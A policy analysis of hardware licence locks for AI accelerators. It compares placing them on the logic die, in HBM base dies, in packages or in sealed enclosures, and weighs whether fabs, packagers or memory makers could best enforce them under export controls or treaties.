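Panel-level packaging could eventually make large packages cheaper, because rectangular panels waste less area at the edges than round wafers do. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 12 square interposers 67 millimetres wide, roughly the size of TSMC's largest today. A square panel 500 millimetres wide fits 49, about four times as many on 3.5 times the area. If TSMC is the only company mass-producing packages of this size, no rival is yet making them in volume on panels.

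### Would a rule on HBM push designers away from it?

A ban on HBM clearly pushes the industry towards other memory, as with Huawei's 950PR and CXMT's work on 3D DRAM.

A rule that accelerators with HBM must carry licence-enforcing hardware would create a much weaker incentive to switch to other memory, because developers could still buy HBM if they accepted the hardware. Most would switch only if the hardware was a greater burden than the loss of performance, which seems unlikely for training or large-scale text generation as long as the circuitry is cheap and reliable. Developers who badly wanted to avoid operating licences might still switch. They could process prompts on GDDR7 or LPDDR at little extra cost, and generate text on them if they had enough chips and electricity.

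What the rule covers would also depend on its wording. The existing US density threshold for HBM does not cover graphics memory. SRAM is built into the logic die, so no memory maker sells it separately. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* reports that Samsung makes the Groq chip on a 4-nanometre process. The chip contains no HBM and does not come from TSMC, so a rule on HBM stacks or CoWoS would not cover it. A government could close much of this gap by defining accelerators by their arithmetic speed and total memory bandwidth, whatever kind of memory they use. It would then have to apply the rule to companies beyond the three HBM makers and TSMC's packaging plants.

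## How could an operating licence be built into the memory or the package?

Hardware that enforces an operating licence needs a circuit that can check a signature, and it must control something the accelerator cannot run without. Designers could put this lock on the logic die, in the base die of the memory, in the package between the dies, or in an enclosure around the finished accelerator. Researchers have published designs for locks on the logic die and in the enclosure. The idea that the memory could hold a lock is mostly an inference from what the newest base dies can do. Research on security inside packages mainly concerns counterfeit or malicious parts.

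### The licence protocol

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the basic exchange between a lock and a licensor, the body that decides who may use the accelerator:

1. The lock generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and the accelerator's owner sends it to the licensor.
2. If the licensor approves, it signs the nonce with a secret private key and returns the result as a licence.
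3. The lock checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the lock adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the accelerator works. When it reaches zero, the lock blocks the operation it controls until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents owners from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million accelerators have 10,000 locks each, and every lock needs a new licence twice a day for five years. The licensor would sign more than 36 trillion licences, but with 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is only about one in 10 trillion trillion.

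The lock stays closed by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled accelerator that has no internet connection. To disable an accelerator under this protocol, the licensor only has to stop signing licences. Nonces and licences can travel by any route, including on a storage device, so a data centre cut off from the internet can still renew its licence.

An allowance can cover a period of time or an amount of work. An earlier design, from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), counts clock cycles. Nvidia's A100 runs at about 1.41 billion cycles a second, so a one-week allowance for a chip in constant use would be about 850 trillion cycles. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle and save up cycles for later.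 A secure clock would prevent this, but designers would then have to protect the clock as well.

Short licence terms let the licensor cut off an accelerator quickly, but a network fault could stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests terms measured in days.

An accelerator without a licence could stop completely or merely slow down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, for a GPU that drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells processors on a similar principle, with features that customers pay to unlock. Petrie and Aarne also consider a guaranteed minimum speed that the licensor could never take away. This would limit the licensor's power over customers, but if the guaranteed mode had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. The US rule on licence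 keys may not cover a key that only restores full speed, which is another reason to prefer a full stop.

Whoever holds the private key controls every lock with the matching public key. Petrie leaves open who that should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. Each licence could require signatures from several parties, and different batches of chips could use different keys, so that one theft would not unlock every chip. The licensor would also need to keep backups of each key in several places, because the accelerators that depend on a key would stop working permanently if every copy were lost.

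### On the logic die

Petrie's main design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the logic die. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right, only while it has an allowance. If even a few blocks stop, the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks throughout every chip without damaging the circuits next to them.

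Most of a block consists of the signature-checking circuit, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. A random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000 transistors:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks need not slow the chip, because designers can put them where signals arrive earlier than required. Petrie does not estimate the cost. The silicon would be cheap, so most of the cost would probably be in design and testing.

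The blocks also have to send out their nonces. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of data per renewal, which is only enough for roughly 600 nonces of 128 bits. With 10,000 blocks, each renewal would send 160 kilobytes. That is still a small file, but a company that guards its AI models closely may object to any regular outgoing data.

The accelerator's designer would add the blocks, and the logic fab would print them into every die, so nobody could skip the lock at a later stage of production. But the scheme depends entirely on companies like Nvidia cooperating, and auditors would have to check that no useful part of the chip works without passing through several blocks. Petrie suggests catching changes made in the factory by taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the approved design.

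A licence check could be added faster in firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's small control processors. Many accelerators already check that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, so an update could add the licence check to existing chips. The 2024 firmware design works this way. But the chip then has one licence check instead of thousands, and Petrie and Aarne note that such checks do not fully withstand physical attacks.

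### In the memory's base die

Petrie and Aarne consider the memory a promising place for a lock, because HBM is hard to make and one design could serve many kinds of accelerator. Petrie also suggests putting some security blocks in logic layers within an HBM stack, where they would be harder to reach physically. Neither work gives a circuit for the lock, so the details below are inferences from how HBM operates.

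All data moving between the DRAM dies and the processor passes through the base die, so a lock there could block access to everything in the memory. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains that the switch to a logic process for HBM4 base dies leaves room for additional circuitry. Engineers would have to adapt the lock to each of the three memory makers' processes, which still differ, as Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies*.

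#### Slowing the memory without causing errors

Whether a base die can slow the processor smoothly depends on where the memory controller is. The controller queues the processor's requests, turns them into DRAM commands and times each command. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) explains that in current HBM systems all of this happens on the processor's logic die. The controller relies on data arriving after a known delay, so a base die that returned data late would cause errors. A lock in an ordinary HBM4 stack could therefore stop the accelerator easily, but slowing it would be difficult.

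In one arrangement that Yogananda and Li model, the base die takes over some maintenance work, such as refreshing the stored data, and signals to the logic die which sections of memory are busy. A lock might limit bandwidth by using the same signal to mark every section as busy nine-tenths of the time. The processor's designer would have to support the signal, but a processor without that support would get errors instead of extra bandwidth.

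A lock can easily slow the memory if the whole controller moves to the base die. The processor then sends requests and waits for responses, which the lock only has to release more slowly. In Yogananda and Li's simulations, moving the controller keeps about 99% or more of the bandwidth, though each access takes 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer. The move adds 7.1 square millimetres of circuitry to each base die but frees 16.9 square millimetres on the logic die. The hottest DRAM die warms from 85°C to 89.5°C, still below the limit of 95°C.

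Chip designers thus have a commercial reason to move the controller, whether or not anyone requires licences. Nvidia apparently plans to move it from the GPU to the base die in NVHBM, its custom version of HBM4E, according to *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리* (박, 2026). Nvidia has reportedly asked all three memory makers to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for the base die. Samsung has agreed, according to *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026). Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next base die, according to *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026).

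#### What the lock would add

The lock could take up very little of the memory's base die. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a circuit that limits how often one part of a chip can send data to another. It needs about 260 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each, for every channel it controls, so an HBM4 stack with 32 channels would need about 8,300. At 25 transistors each, the flip-flops would use about 210,000 transistors, and one of Petrie's licence blocks would add 40,000. If the process fits 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, the lock would occupy less than 0.01 of the base die's roughly 100 square millimetres. With a hundred licence blocks, it would still occupy only about 0.14 square millimetres. With a valid licence, the limiter would let data through at close to full speed.

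For a standard stack, the memory maker would include the lock in its base-die design, even if TSMC manufactured that die. All three memory makers could build in the same public key without needing the private one.

Custom base dies make this less clear. Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at KAIST in Korea, told 박 that memory makers still lead most of the design work and that chip designers only make requests. But Yoon thinks memory makers could come to concentrate on the DRAM dies if customers design most of the base die. If Nvidia designed the part of the base die that contains the lock, the lock would depend on Nvidia's cooperation, as a lock on the logic die would.

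A lock in each stack would also make licensing simpler to run. For a million accelerators with eight stacks each, weekly renewal would require about 13 signatures a second, compared with about 16,500 if each logic die had 10,000 locked blocks. But an attacker would have only eight locks to defeat per accelerator instead of thousands, so designers would probably want several in each base die.

#### A lock that works with any processor

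The main advantage of a memory lock is that it works regardless of which processor a company attaches. The nonces and licences would probably have to pass through the processor, but the processor would not need to be trusted. If it delivered a false licence or none, the memory would stay locked.

A lock on Nvidia's logic die has no effect on memory that a smuggler removes from the package. But a stack with its own lock would still need a licence if a workshop desoldered it and a Chinese company joined it to a Huawei logic die. Locks in the stacks could not affect accelerators without HBM, or stacks made without locks.

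### What a loss of bandwidth would do

With a tenth of its bandwidth, an H100 running a 70-gigabyte model could generate one stream of text at no more than about 5 tokens per second, down from 48. For Nvidia's Rubin, the maximum would fall from 314 to 31. But Rubin would still have 2.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about two-thirds of what a fully licensed H100 has. A rule would therefore work better if it set the locked speed as a fixed number of gigabytes per second, because under a fixed percentage each new generation would be faster without a licence than the one before.

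Real slowdowns could be smaller, because accelerators often do not use all their bandwidth. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running the matrix calculations that dominate language models. They restricted one resource at a time, either cutting it to an eighth of its normal level or, for delays, making them eight times as long. They wanted to slow misbehaving AI systems, but a licence lock could trigger the same kind of restriction. The last column below is an inference.

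| Restriction | Speed lost reading prompts | Speed lost generating text | Where the circuit could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 34% | 51% | Base die or logic die |
| HBM clock speed | 60% | 68% | Base die or logic die |
| HBM delay | 12% | 36% | Base die or logic die |
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | Logic die |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | Logic die |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | Logic die |

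All the processor's cores share the L2 cache, which is fast memory on the logic die. Restricting this cache can slow an accelerator more than restricting HBM bandwidth does, but only the designer of the logic die can add the circuits to restrict it.

Cutting HBM bandwidth to an eighth slowed the simulated chip by 51%. The loss would have been 87.5% if bandwidth had been the only limit from the start, so the chip had a good deal of bandwidth to spare. Once that spare bandwidth is gone, speed should fall in proportion to any further cut. At a tenth of normal bandwidth, the simulated A100 would therefore still generate text at about 39% of its normal speed and read prompts at about 53%.

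Cutting bandwidth to a tenth would seriously handicap an unlicensed accelerator for some uses but leave it well worth having. To reach the 1% in the RAND proposal, the lock would have to cut bandwidth to about a four-hundredth for generating text and a five-hundredth for reading prompts. Restricting several things at once could also help, since Ma and Forzani found that cutting the HBM's clock speed and bandwidth together slowed text generation more than the separate effects of each cut would suggest.

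These restrictions take effect almost at once. The slowest, shrinking the L2 cache, took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, which looks like a slip). Each of the proposed circuits adds at most about 10,000 flip-flops.

The results come from a simulation of a chip introduced in 2020, and newer accelerators may respond differently. In the text-generation test, the simulated chip handled 128 requests at once. An accelerator serving a single user does less arithmetic for each byte it reads, so it might lose more performance.

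### In the package: security chiplets and active interposers

A packager cannot change the circuits of a logic die that arrives from the fab, but it can place another small die, or chiplet, next to it. It could also use an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wiring. Most research on these two approaches is for companies that buy dies from several suppliers and want to detect fakes or misbehaving parts. The idea of using them to enforce operating licences on an accelerator is an inference from that research.

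#### Checking that each die is genuine

*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) proposes giving every die in a package a unique signature, which could come from tiny manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. Each die converts its signature into a short code, and several trusted dies check the code together. In the paper's evaluation, a check takes under a microsecond and the circuits add as little as 0.48% to the area. An earlier scheme, *SAFE-SiP* (2025), added between about 1% and 8% to the area of a range of processor designs.

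These checks would barely slow an accelerator, because it could run them at startup. However, the logic die would have to supply a signature and stop working if the check failed. If the logic die can run without the security chiplet, a packager could leave the chiplet out and still sell a working accelerator. Nvidia could design a logic die that will not start without a signed message from the chiplet, but then part of the lock would be on the logic die anyway.

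The packager would install the chiplet, and the chiplet's manufacturer would build in the licensor's public key. Someone would also have to record each die's signature in a trusted place before the checks could work. The research includes no cost estimate for these steps. More packages would probably fail, since every extra die adds another connection that can go wrong.

#### Controlling the traffic between dies

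A packager could build a lock that works without the logic die's help if all the data the processor needs passed through it. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, designed an active interposer on this principle. It checks all communication between the dies on top of it and blocks anything that breaks its rules. They assume that those dies may be malicious, so the security does not rely on their cooperation. They rejected a separate security chiplet because it would be a bottleneck for all the traffic.

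Their design connects 64 very simple processor cores to shared memory. The security features increase power use by 13%, circuit area by 9% and the delay of the slowest signal path by 1%, but don't change the size of the interposer. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubles most of these increases.

These percentages are a poor guide to AI accelerators. The simulated system could run at only about 100 million cycles per second, while a single data wire in HBM4 carries 8 billion bits per second, and each stack has 2,048 of these wires. An interposer that checked traffic at that rate would need much faster circuits, and nobody seems to have shown how much power they would use or how much heat they would produce. A simpler lock that only switched the wires on and off would probably use less power and produce less heat, but it would still need transistors on very fast connections.

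Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) note in *InterPUF* that interposers usually contain only fixed metal wiring, so most today have no transistors for a licensing circuit. They propose putting authentication circuits into an interposer with adjustable connections, adding 0.23% in area and 0.072% in power, but they describe such interposers as a research topic. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the active circuits to a small piece of silicon, such as Intel's EMIB bridge. The silicon bridges in TSMC's CoWoS-L might also be suitable, though this too is an inference.

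### Around the finished accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the accelerator, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It could check licences and also record how the owner uses the accelerator, for example to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size.

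Petrie and Aarne develop a version in which all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which could block them if there were no licence. The processor could be designed without much knowledge of the accelerator's internal design, so one model could work with chips from several companies. But anyone who removed the accelerator from the enclosure intact would have an ordinary, unlocked chip.

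A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of damage if someone opens it, so it works only if inspectors visit. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator when it detects a break-in. Petrie and Aarne expect a project could prepare a basic tamper-evident enclosure for deployment in one to three years. A tamper-responsive one would probably take longer, because it has to detect an attack and respond before the attacker can block the response. Petrie and Aarne think a national intelligence agency could probably get through even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

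A sealed case must also let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for an accelerator like Nvidia's B200, without giving an attacker a way in. An enclosure for a whole rack would be easier to design, but it would complicate repairs. If 1% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has about an even chance of at least one failure within a year. The operator would need spare accelerators inside, or permission to open the rack under supervision.

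How much data the guarantee processor must handle depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its HBM, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively, though dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. To start quickly, they favour replacing the network card, which connects the accelerator to the wider data centre, because other companies could make a new one without redesigning the accelerator.

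A packager might be able to fit an enclosure the size of a single chip, whereas a server manufacturer or data-centre operator would have to install a larger one. The later the enclosure is fitted, the more chances there are to divert accelerators before they have a lock. A group of governments or other parties could hold the signing keys, and the guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of those parties signed them. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be public so that each party can check it for hidden functions.

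They suggest that data-centre operators might accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. These figures are targets for designers, and nobody has yet built a complete system to compare with them.

### How ready are these designs?

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. Licence-checking off-switches and guarantee processors are both rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Requiring several parties to give cryptographic approval for a training run is rated "speculative". A weaker form of licensing that builds on security features already in commercial chips is rated "near-term". The ratings are based on work published up to April 2026, so they could leave out unpublished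 projects at chip companies.

| Place for the lock | What researchers have published | What remains an inference | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | A circuit design with size estimates | How well it works in a real accelerator | Requires R&D |
| HBM base die | Suggestions to put a lock there | The circuit and its effect on the processor | Not rated separately |
| Security chiplet or active interposer | Designs to authenticate dies and control traffic | Their use for licences, at the speed of HBM | Not rated separately |
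| Enclosure with guarantee processor | A system design and a research plan | Its security and cost at full scale | Requires R&D |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It treats licences for AI chips as a future option and lists tampering, privacy, cost and lead time among the open problems. Tampering seems the hardest of these, because an owner can work on a chip in private for as long as it takes. A government with its own chip laboratories might break a lock that would stop a smuggling company.

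Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older accelerators would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, accelerators with locks would replace the older ones for this work between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years is based on the world's stock of computing power growing at its earlier pace, and the period would be longer if growth slowed. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

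Neither estimate is specific to base dies. Nvidia plans to use HBM4E in accelerators due in the second half of 2027, so it is probably too late to add a new lock to the first HBM4E base dies. A later generation is more realistic. A standard base die could then bring the lock to many accelerators without waiting for each designer to change its logic die. But if every large customer has its own base die by then, engineers would have to add the lock to each design separately, which would lose much of the time saved.

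## Who could enforce a licence duty best: memory maker, packager or logic fab?

If a government had to pick one supplier, the packager would probably be best placed to check that accelerators carry a hardware lock that enforces the licence. It handles every part and can switch on the finished product to test the lock. But this test would not expose a hidden way around the lock. Finding that takes an expert review of the chip's full layout, which only the logic fab holds among the three suppliers. The memory maker knows the least about the accelerator, although this would matter much less if the lock were in the memory itself.

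### Enforcement by refusal to supply

The government could make suppliers refuse orders for accelerators without a lock, so it would not have to inspect every data centre. A designer would first give a regulator the chip's full layout and some early samples. If the regulator's engineers agreed that no useful part of the chip ran without an operating licence, they would issue a certificate. The certificate would list the dies and the number of HBM stacks in each package, and include a hash of the layout file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. HBM makers would then sell memory only for certified designs, or packagers would assemble only those designs. Inspectors would test samples and compare the suppliers' records.

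The rule could apply to every package that contains HBM, however weak its processor. This would close the gap that smugglers reportedly exploit by attaching HBM to trivial processors. The regulator could grant case-by-case exemptions for network chips and other products that use HBM. There should be few of these, since four accelerator designers bought over 90% of HBM by value in 2025.

The United States could build such a rule on its existing export controls. A Korean company can currently ship HBM to Taiwan without a US licence. BIS could require an export licence for every destination and exempt stacks meant for certified designs. But export law would not cover accelerators made and sold entirely inside the United States, so Congress would have to pass a separate law for them.

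Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this. The nearest is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt the development of more capable AI. Under Article VI, inspectors would monitor production from HBM manufacture through logic fabrication, testing and packaging, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty makes production conditional on monitoring, whereas a conditional-supply rule would depend on the lock in each accelerator.

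Other authors want security hardware in every new chip but would check for it at the fab, or do not say where. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to make sure they produce only authorised designs, and verifying that new AI chips contain the required mechanisms. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement among chip-producing states, which could require features such as remote enforcement in all advanced chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on Yoshua Bengio's website, an early work on guarantee processors, treats the security of the assembly chain as out of scope.

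*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections and three include licences that a chip's firmware checks. No category in the comparison covers memory makers or packagers refusing to supply designs that lack a licence lock. But Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt all production, because there are so few fabs, HBM makers and packaging plants. If that is right, halting supply to selected designs should be feasible too.

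The closest measure in the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would require exported chips to have some way of revealing diversion, which could be as simple as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The duty would apply to the exported chip, not to the supply of memory or packaging, and a location check would not stop a smuggled chip from running.

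### One order at three stages

Suppose a designer plans to assemble 10,000 packages, each with eight HBM stacks and two logic dies that carry the lock. The designer needs 80,000 stacks and 20,000 logic dies.

#### At the logic fab

The fab starts about 16 weeks before the accelerators ship. Before it makes the masks, the templates from which it prints circuits, it calculates the hash of the designer's layout file and compares it with the hash on the certificate. This one check covers all 20,000 dies. It does not require the fab to analyse the design, something its contracts may forbid. If the designer has removed the lock since certification, the fab finds out before anyone has paid for a wafer.

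The fab can enforce the duty only if it knows the order is for an accelerator. Most of its customers make other things and would not need a certificate, so a dishonest designer could describe an accelerator die as something else. The regulator could require a certificate for every die above a performance threshold, but companies design around thresholds. In 2022 the United States restricted chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made versions for China that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

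Customers can also mislead a fab about who will get the chips, as Sophgo did with TSMC. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats that case as a sign of a wider weakness in the controls on fabs.

Inspectors would also need to know where a fab begins and ends, because a visit to one building might not show them the whole production line. SMIC, for example, once connected an advanced fab to one for older chips with an automated overhead track so that wafers could move between them, according to CSIS.

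#### At the packager

The packager receives the dies and memory stacks about eight weeks before shipment. It can see that the package will contain HBM, so it asks for a certificate whatever the customer calls the processor. After assembly, it switches on the accelerator with no licence installed. The accelerator should stop, or slow down as far as the rule requires. The packager then checks that the accelerator accepts a valid licence and rejects a forged one.

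Test companies such as KYEC already run finished accelerators for other reasons, so enforcing the licence duty there would probably add little time. The regulator would have to sign short-term licences for testing, because the accelerators could not run, and so could not go through burn-in, without them. These licences could not be reused on other accelerators.

The packager could test the lock on every accelerator, and unlike the OSAT attestations under the 2025 rule, the results would describe the finished product. But a designer could build in a secret command that opens the lock, and the accelerator would still pass. Finding a missing lock at this stage is also expensive, because the designer has already paid for the logic and each useless package contains eight good memory stacks.

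#### At the memory maker

The memory maker sees a certificate number, a buyer and a quantity. It can ask the regulator whether the certificate is genuine and whether 80,000 stacks is the right number for 10,000 packages. It would notice an order for 120,000, but not if the buyer sent 8,000 of the 80,000 to a workshop that attached them to unlocked processors, because that happens after the stacks leave the factory.

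If the base die contained a lock, the memory maker would no longer need to know where its stacks were going, because a diverted stack would stay locked. A much simpler rule would then be enough: a ban on selling HBM without a lock. Three companies would have to comply, and inspectors could test stacks from their production lines. This may be the best arrangement in the long run, but nobody has yet published a circuit for such a lock.

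### How the stages compare

The table applies the four tests of a chokepoint to each stage.

| Test | Logic fab | Packager | Memory maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication | TSMC has about 70% of capacity, and rivals are growing | Three firms sell nearly all HBM |
| No quick substitute | Every accelerator needs a logic die | Hard to replace for the largest packages, easier for smaller ones | Hard to replace for training, easier for reading prompts |
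| Few other uses | Poor, since most advanced wafers go into other products | Good | Good |
| Supplier can tell what it is making | Has the full layout but does not see the finished product | Handles every part and can test the result, but cannot see hidden circuits | Knows only the buyer and quantity, unless the lock is in the stack |

The fab does better on the first two tests than the usual case for memory and packaging suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. The draft treaty gives a smaller number, saying that most AI chips came from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. A regulator could easily station inspectors at three plants, but the inspectors would have difficulty picking out the accelerators from everything else the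 plants make.

Inspectors at a logic fab couldn't use HBM to tell AI chips from phone chips, because a logic die on a wafer has no HBM attached yet. According to the draft treaty, inspectors can easily tell the two apart, partly because AI chips have so much HBM, but that is true of finished accelerators. At the fab, they would have to rely on the other sign listed in the treaty, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and phone chips have some of those too.

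The packager is therefore the best choice for a lock on the logic die, as long as the regulator has already reviewed the design. The fab's hash comparison takes so little effort that there is little reason to leave it out. A memory maker acting alone would add little beyond refusing customers without a certificate.

### Combining the checks

#### Following each stack by serial number

The memory maker's records are much more useful when the regulator compares them with the packager's. Suppose every stack stores a serial number. The memory maker reports the serial numbers of the 80,000 stacks it has shipped. The packager reads the eight serial numbers in each working accelerator and reports them with the accelerator's own number. The regulator's database then flags any stack that never appears in an accelerator or appears in two.

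This is stricter than the stack count in License Exception HBM, which allows 1% to go missing and does not identify the missing stacks. If a Korean stack turned up in a Huawei accelerator, investigators could also find out when it left the factory and who had it last.

Failed packages are the weak point. If 95% of the packages work, the order yields 9,500 accelerators containing 76,000 stacks. The other 4,000 stacks are in the 500 failed packages, and many may still be good. A dishonest packager could remove the good ones and sell enough memory for up to 500 unlocked accelerators. The database would not show which stacks were really lost, because a dead stack's serial number cannot be read.

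The draft treaty addresses this sensibly by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and by banning the salvage of parts without permission. A packager could likewise keep its failed packages until an inspector had watched their destruction. The packager might also report working packages as failed and sell them as finished accelerators, but those would at least have locks.

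#### How many samples to take

Some checks destroy the accelerator, such as taking it apart to photograph its circuits, so inspectors can do them only on samples. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their work on guarantee processors, suggest testing one device in a thousand very thoroughly. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

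1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

(Their footnote calls this the chance that inspectors sample none of them, which is a slip.)

Sampling one in a thousand of the 9,500 accelerators in the order would mean testing about ten. At $40,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for an Nvidia B300, the samples would cost $400,000, or 0.1% of the order, plus the laboratory work. If the lock were missing from the masks, every die would lack it and the first sample would show it. But if someone altered only 100 of the accelerators after fabrication, ten samples would have about a 10% chance of catching one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 280 samples and cost around $11 million, or 3% of the order.

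It therefore makes sense to photograph a few samples to check the design, and to run the packager's cheap switch-on test on every accelerator. Inspectors should choose the samples themselves and arrive with little warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections with random samples, including soon after production. Similarly, Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, objects that the "periodic" audits required by the Chip Security Act would not stop an owner from moving things before the auditors arrive.

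#### Can memory and packaging replace a rule at the fab?

Not completely. Only a rule on the fab or the designer would cover accelerators without HBM, such as Nvidia's Groq chips.

Memory makers and packagers are most useful as enforcers when the logic comes from a fab outside the scheme. A designer could have an uncertified die made in a country that had not joined, but would still need HBM from one of three companies inside the scheme. None of these checks would cover an accelerator that Huawei designs, SMIC fabricates and a Chinese packager joins to memory from CXMT. That gap is small today because CXMT makes so little HBM, but it will probably grow.

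### How independent is TSMC's second check?

For most leading accelerators, TSMC both makes the logic and packages it, so a check at the packager would not be independent of the fab. TSMC also makes some HBM base dies, so if the lock were in the base die, TSMC might be making the logic, the lock and the package.

If the designer is cheating, the packaging check is still worth having because it uses different evidence. A false description may fool the staff who accept a wafer order, but an unlocked accelerator will still switch on when tested. In the known failure at TSMC, a customer deceived the company. If TSMC were dishonest, or a government put pressure on it, a second check by the same company would be worth very little.

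Aarne and Petrie suggest that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, that the chips from each production line go to randomly chosen test facilities, and that each major group of countries have a representative on site. A regulator could apply the same approach to whole accelerators by having its own staff or an independent company such as KYEC do the switch-on test. KYEC is also Taiwanese, so using it would protect better against a dishonest company than against pressure from Taiwan's government.

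Memory makers would be a more independent check, since they are in Korea and the United States and keep their own shipping records. TSMC could not hide extra packages from a serial-number database unless it could also get extra memory stacks. Samsung is the exception because it can make the logic, the memory and the package itself, so an accelerator made entirely by Samsung would need an outside tester even more than one made by TSMC.

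An international scheme has the further problem that some members will not trust the suppliers at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips. China would have good reason to suspect a lock that an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think this could raise the overhead from perhaps 5% to 10%, which they consider bearable.

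Inspections in Taiwan are harder to arrange because most countries do not recognise it as a state. The draft treaty proposes that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections without signing, much as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the companies stand to lose

#### Sales and trust

Chip designers worry most about losing foreign customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that security features could use extra power or slow a chip down, and that foreign suppliers could then present themselves as more neutral. The objection is stronger for operating licences than for the location checks in the Chip Security Act, because whoever signs the licences could switch off a customer's data centre. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one party holding that power. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip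 might help, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Locks could also increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a government able to control chips after export has less reason to ban exporting them. They concede that a government would need to be extremely confident in the locks before relaxing its rules for rivals. The extra sales are more likely to come from countries that are neither allies nor rivals, such as those in South-East Asia that BIS added to its licence requirements in November 2026.

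The industry's claims about feasibility deserve some scepticism. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says staff from Nvidia, an association member, privately told him the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The conversation he describes was also about tracking, which is easier than building a lock that can withstand attack.

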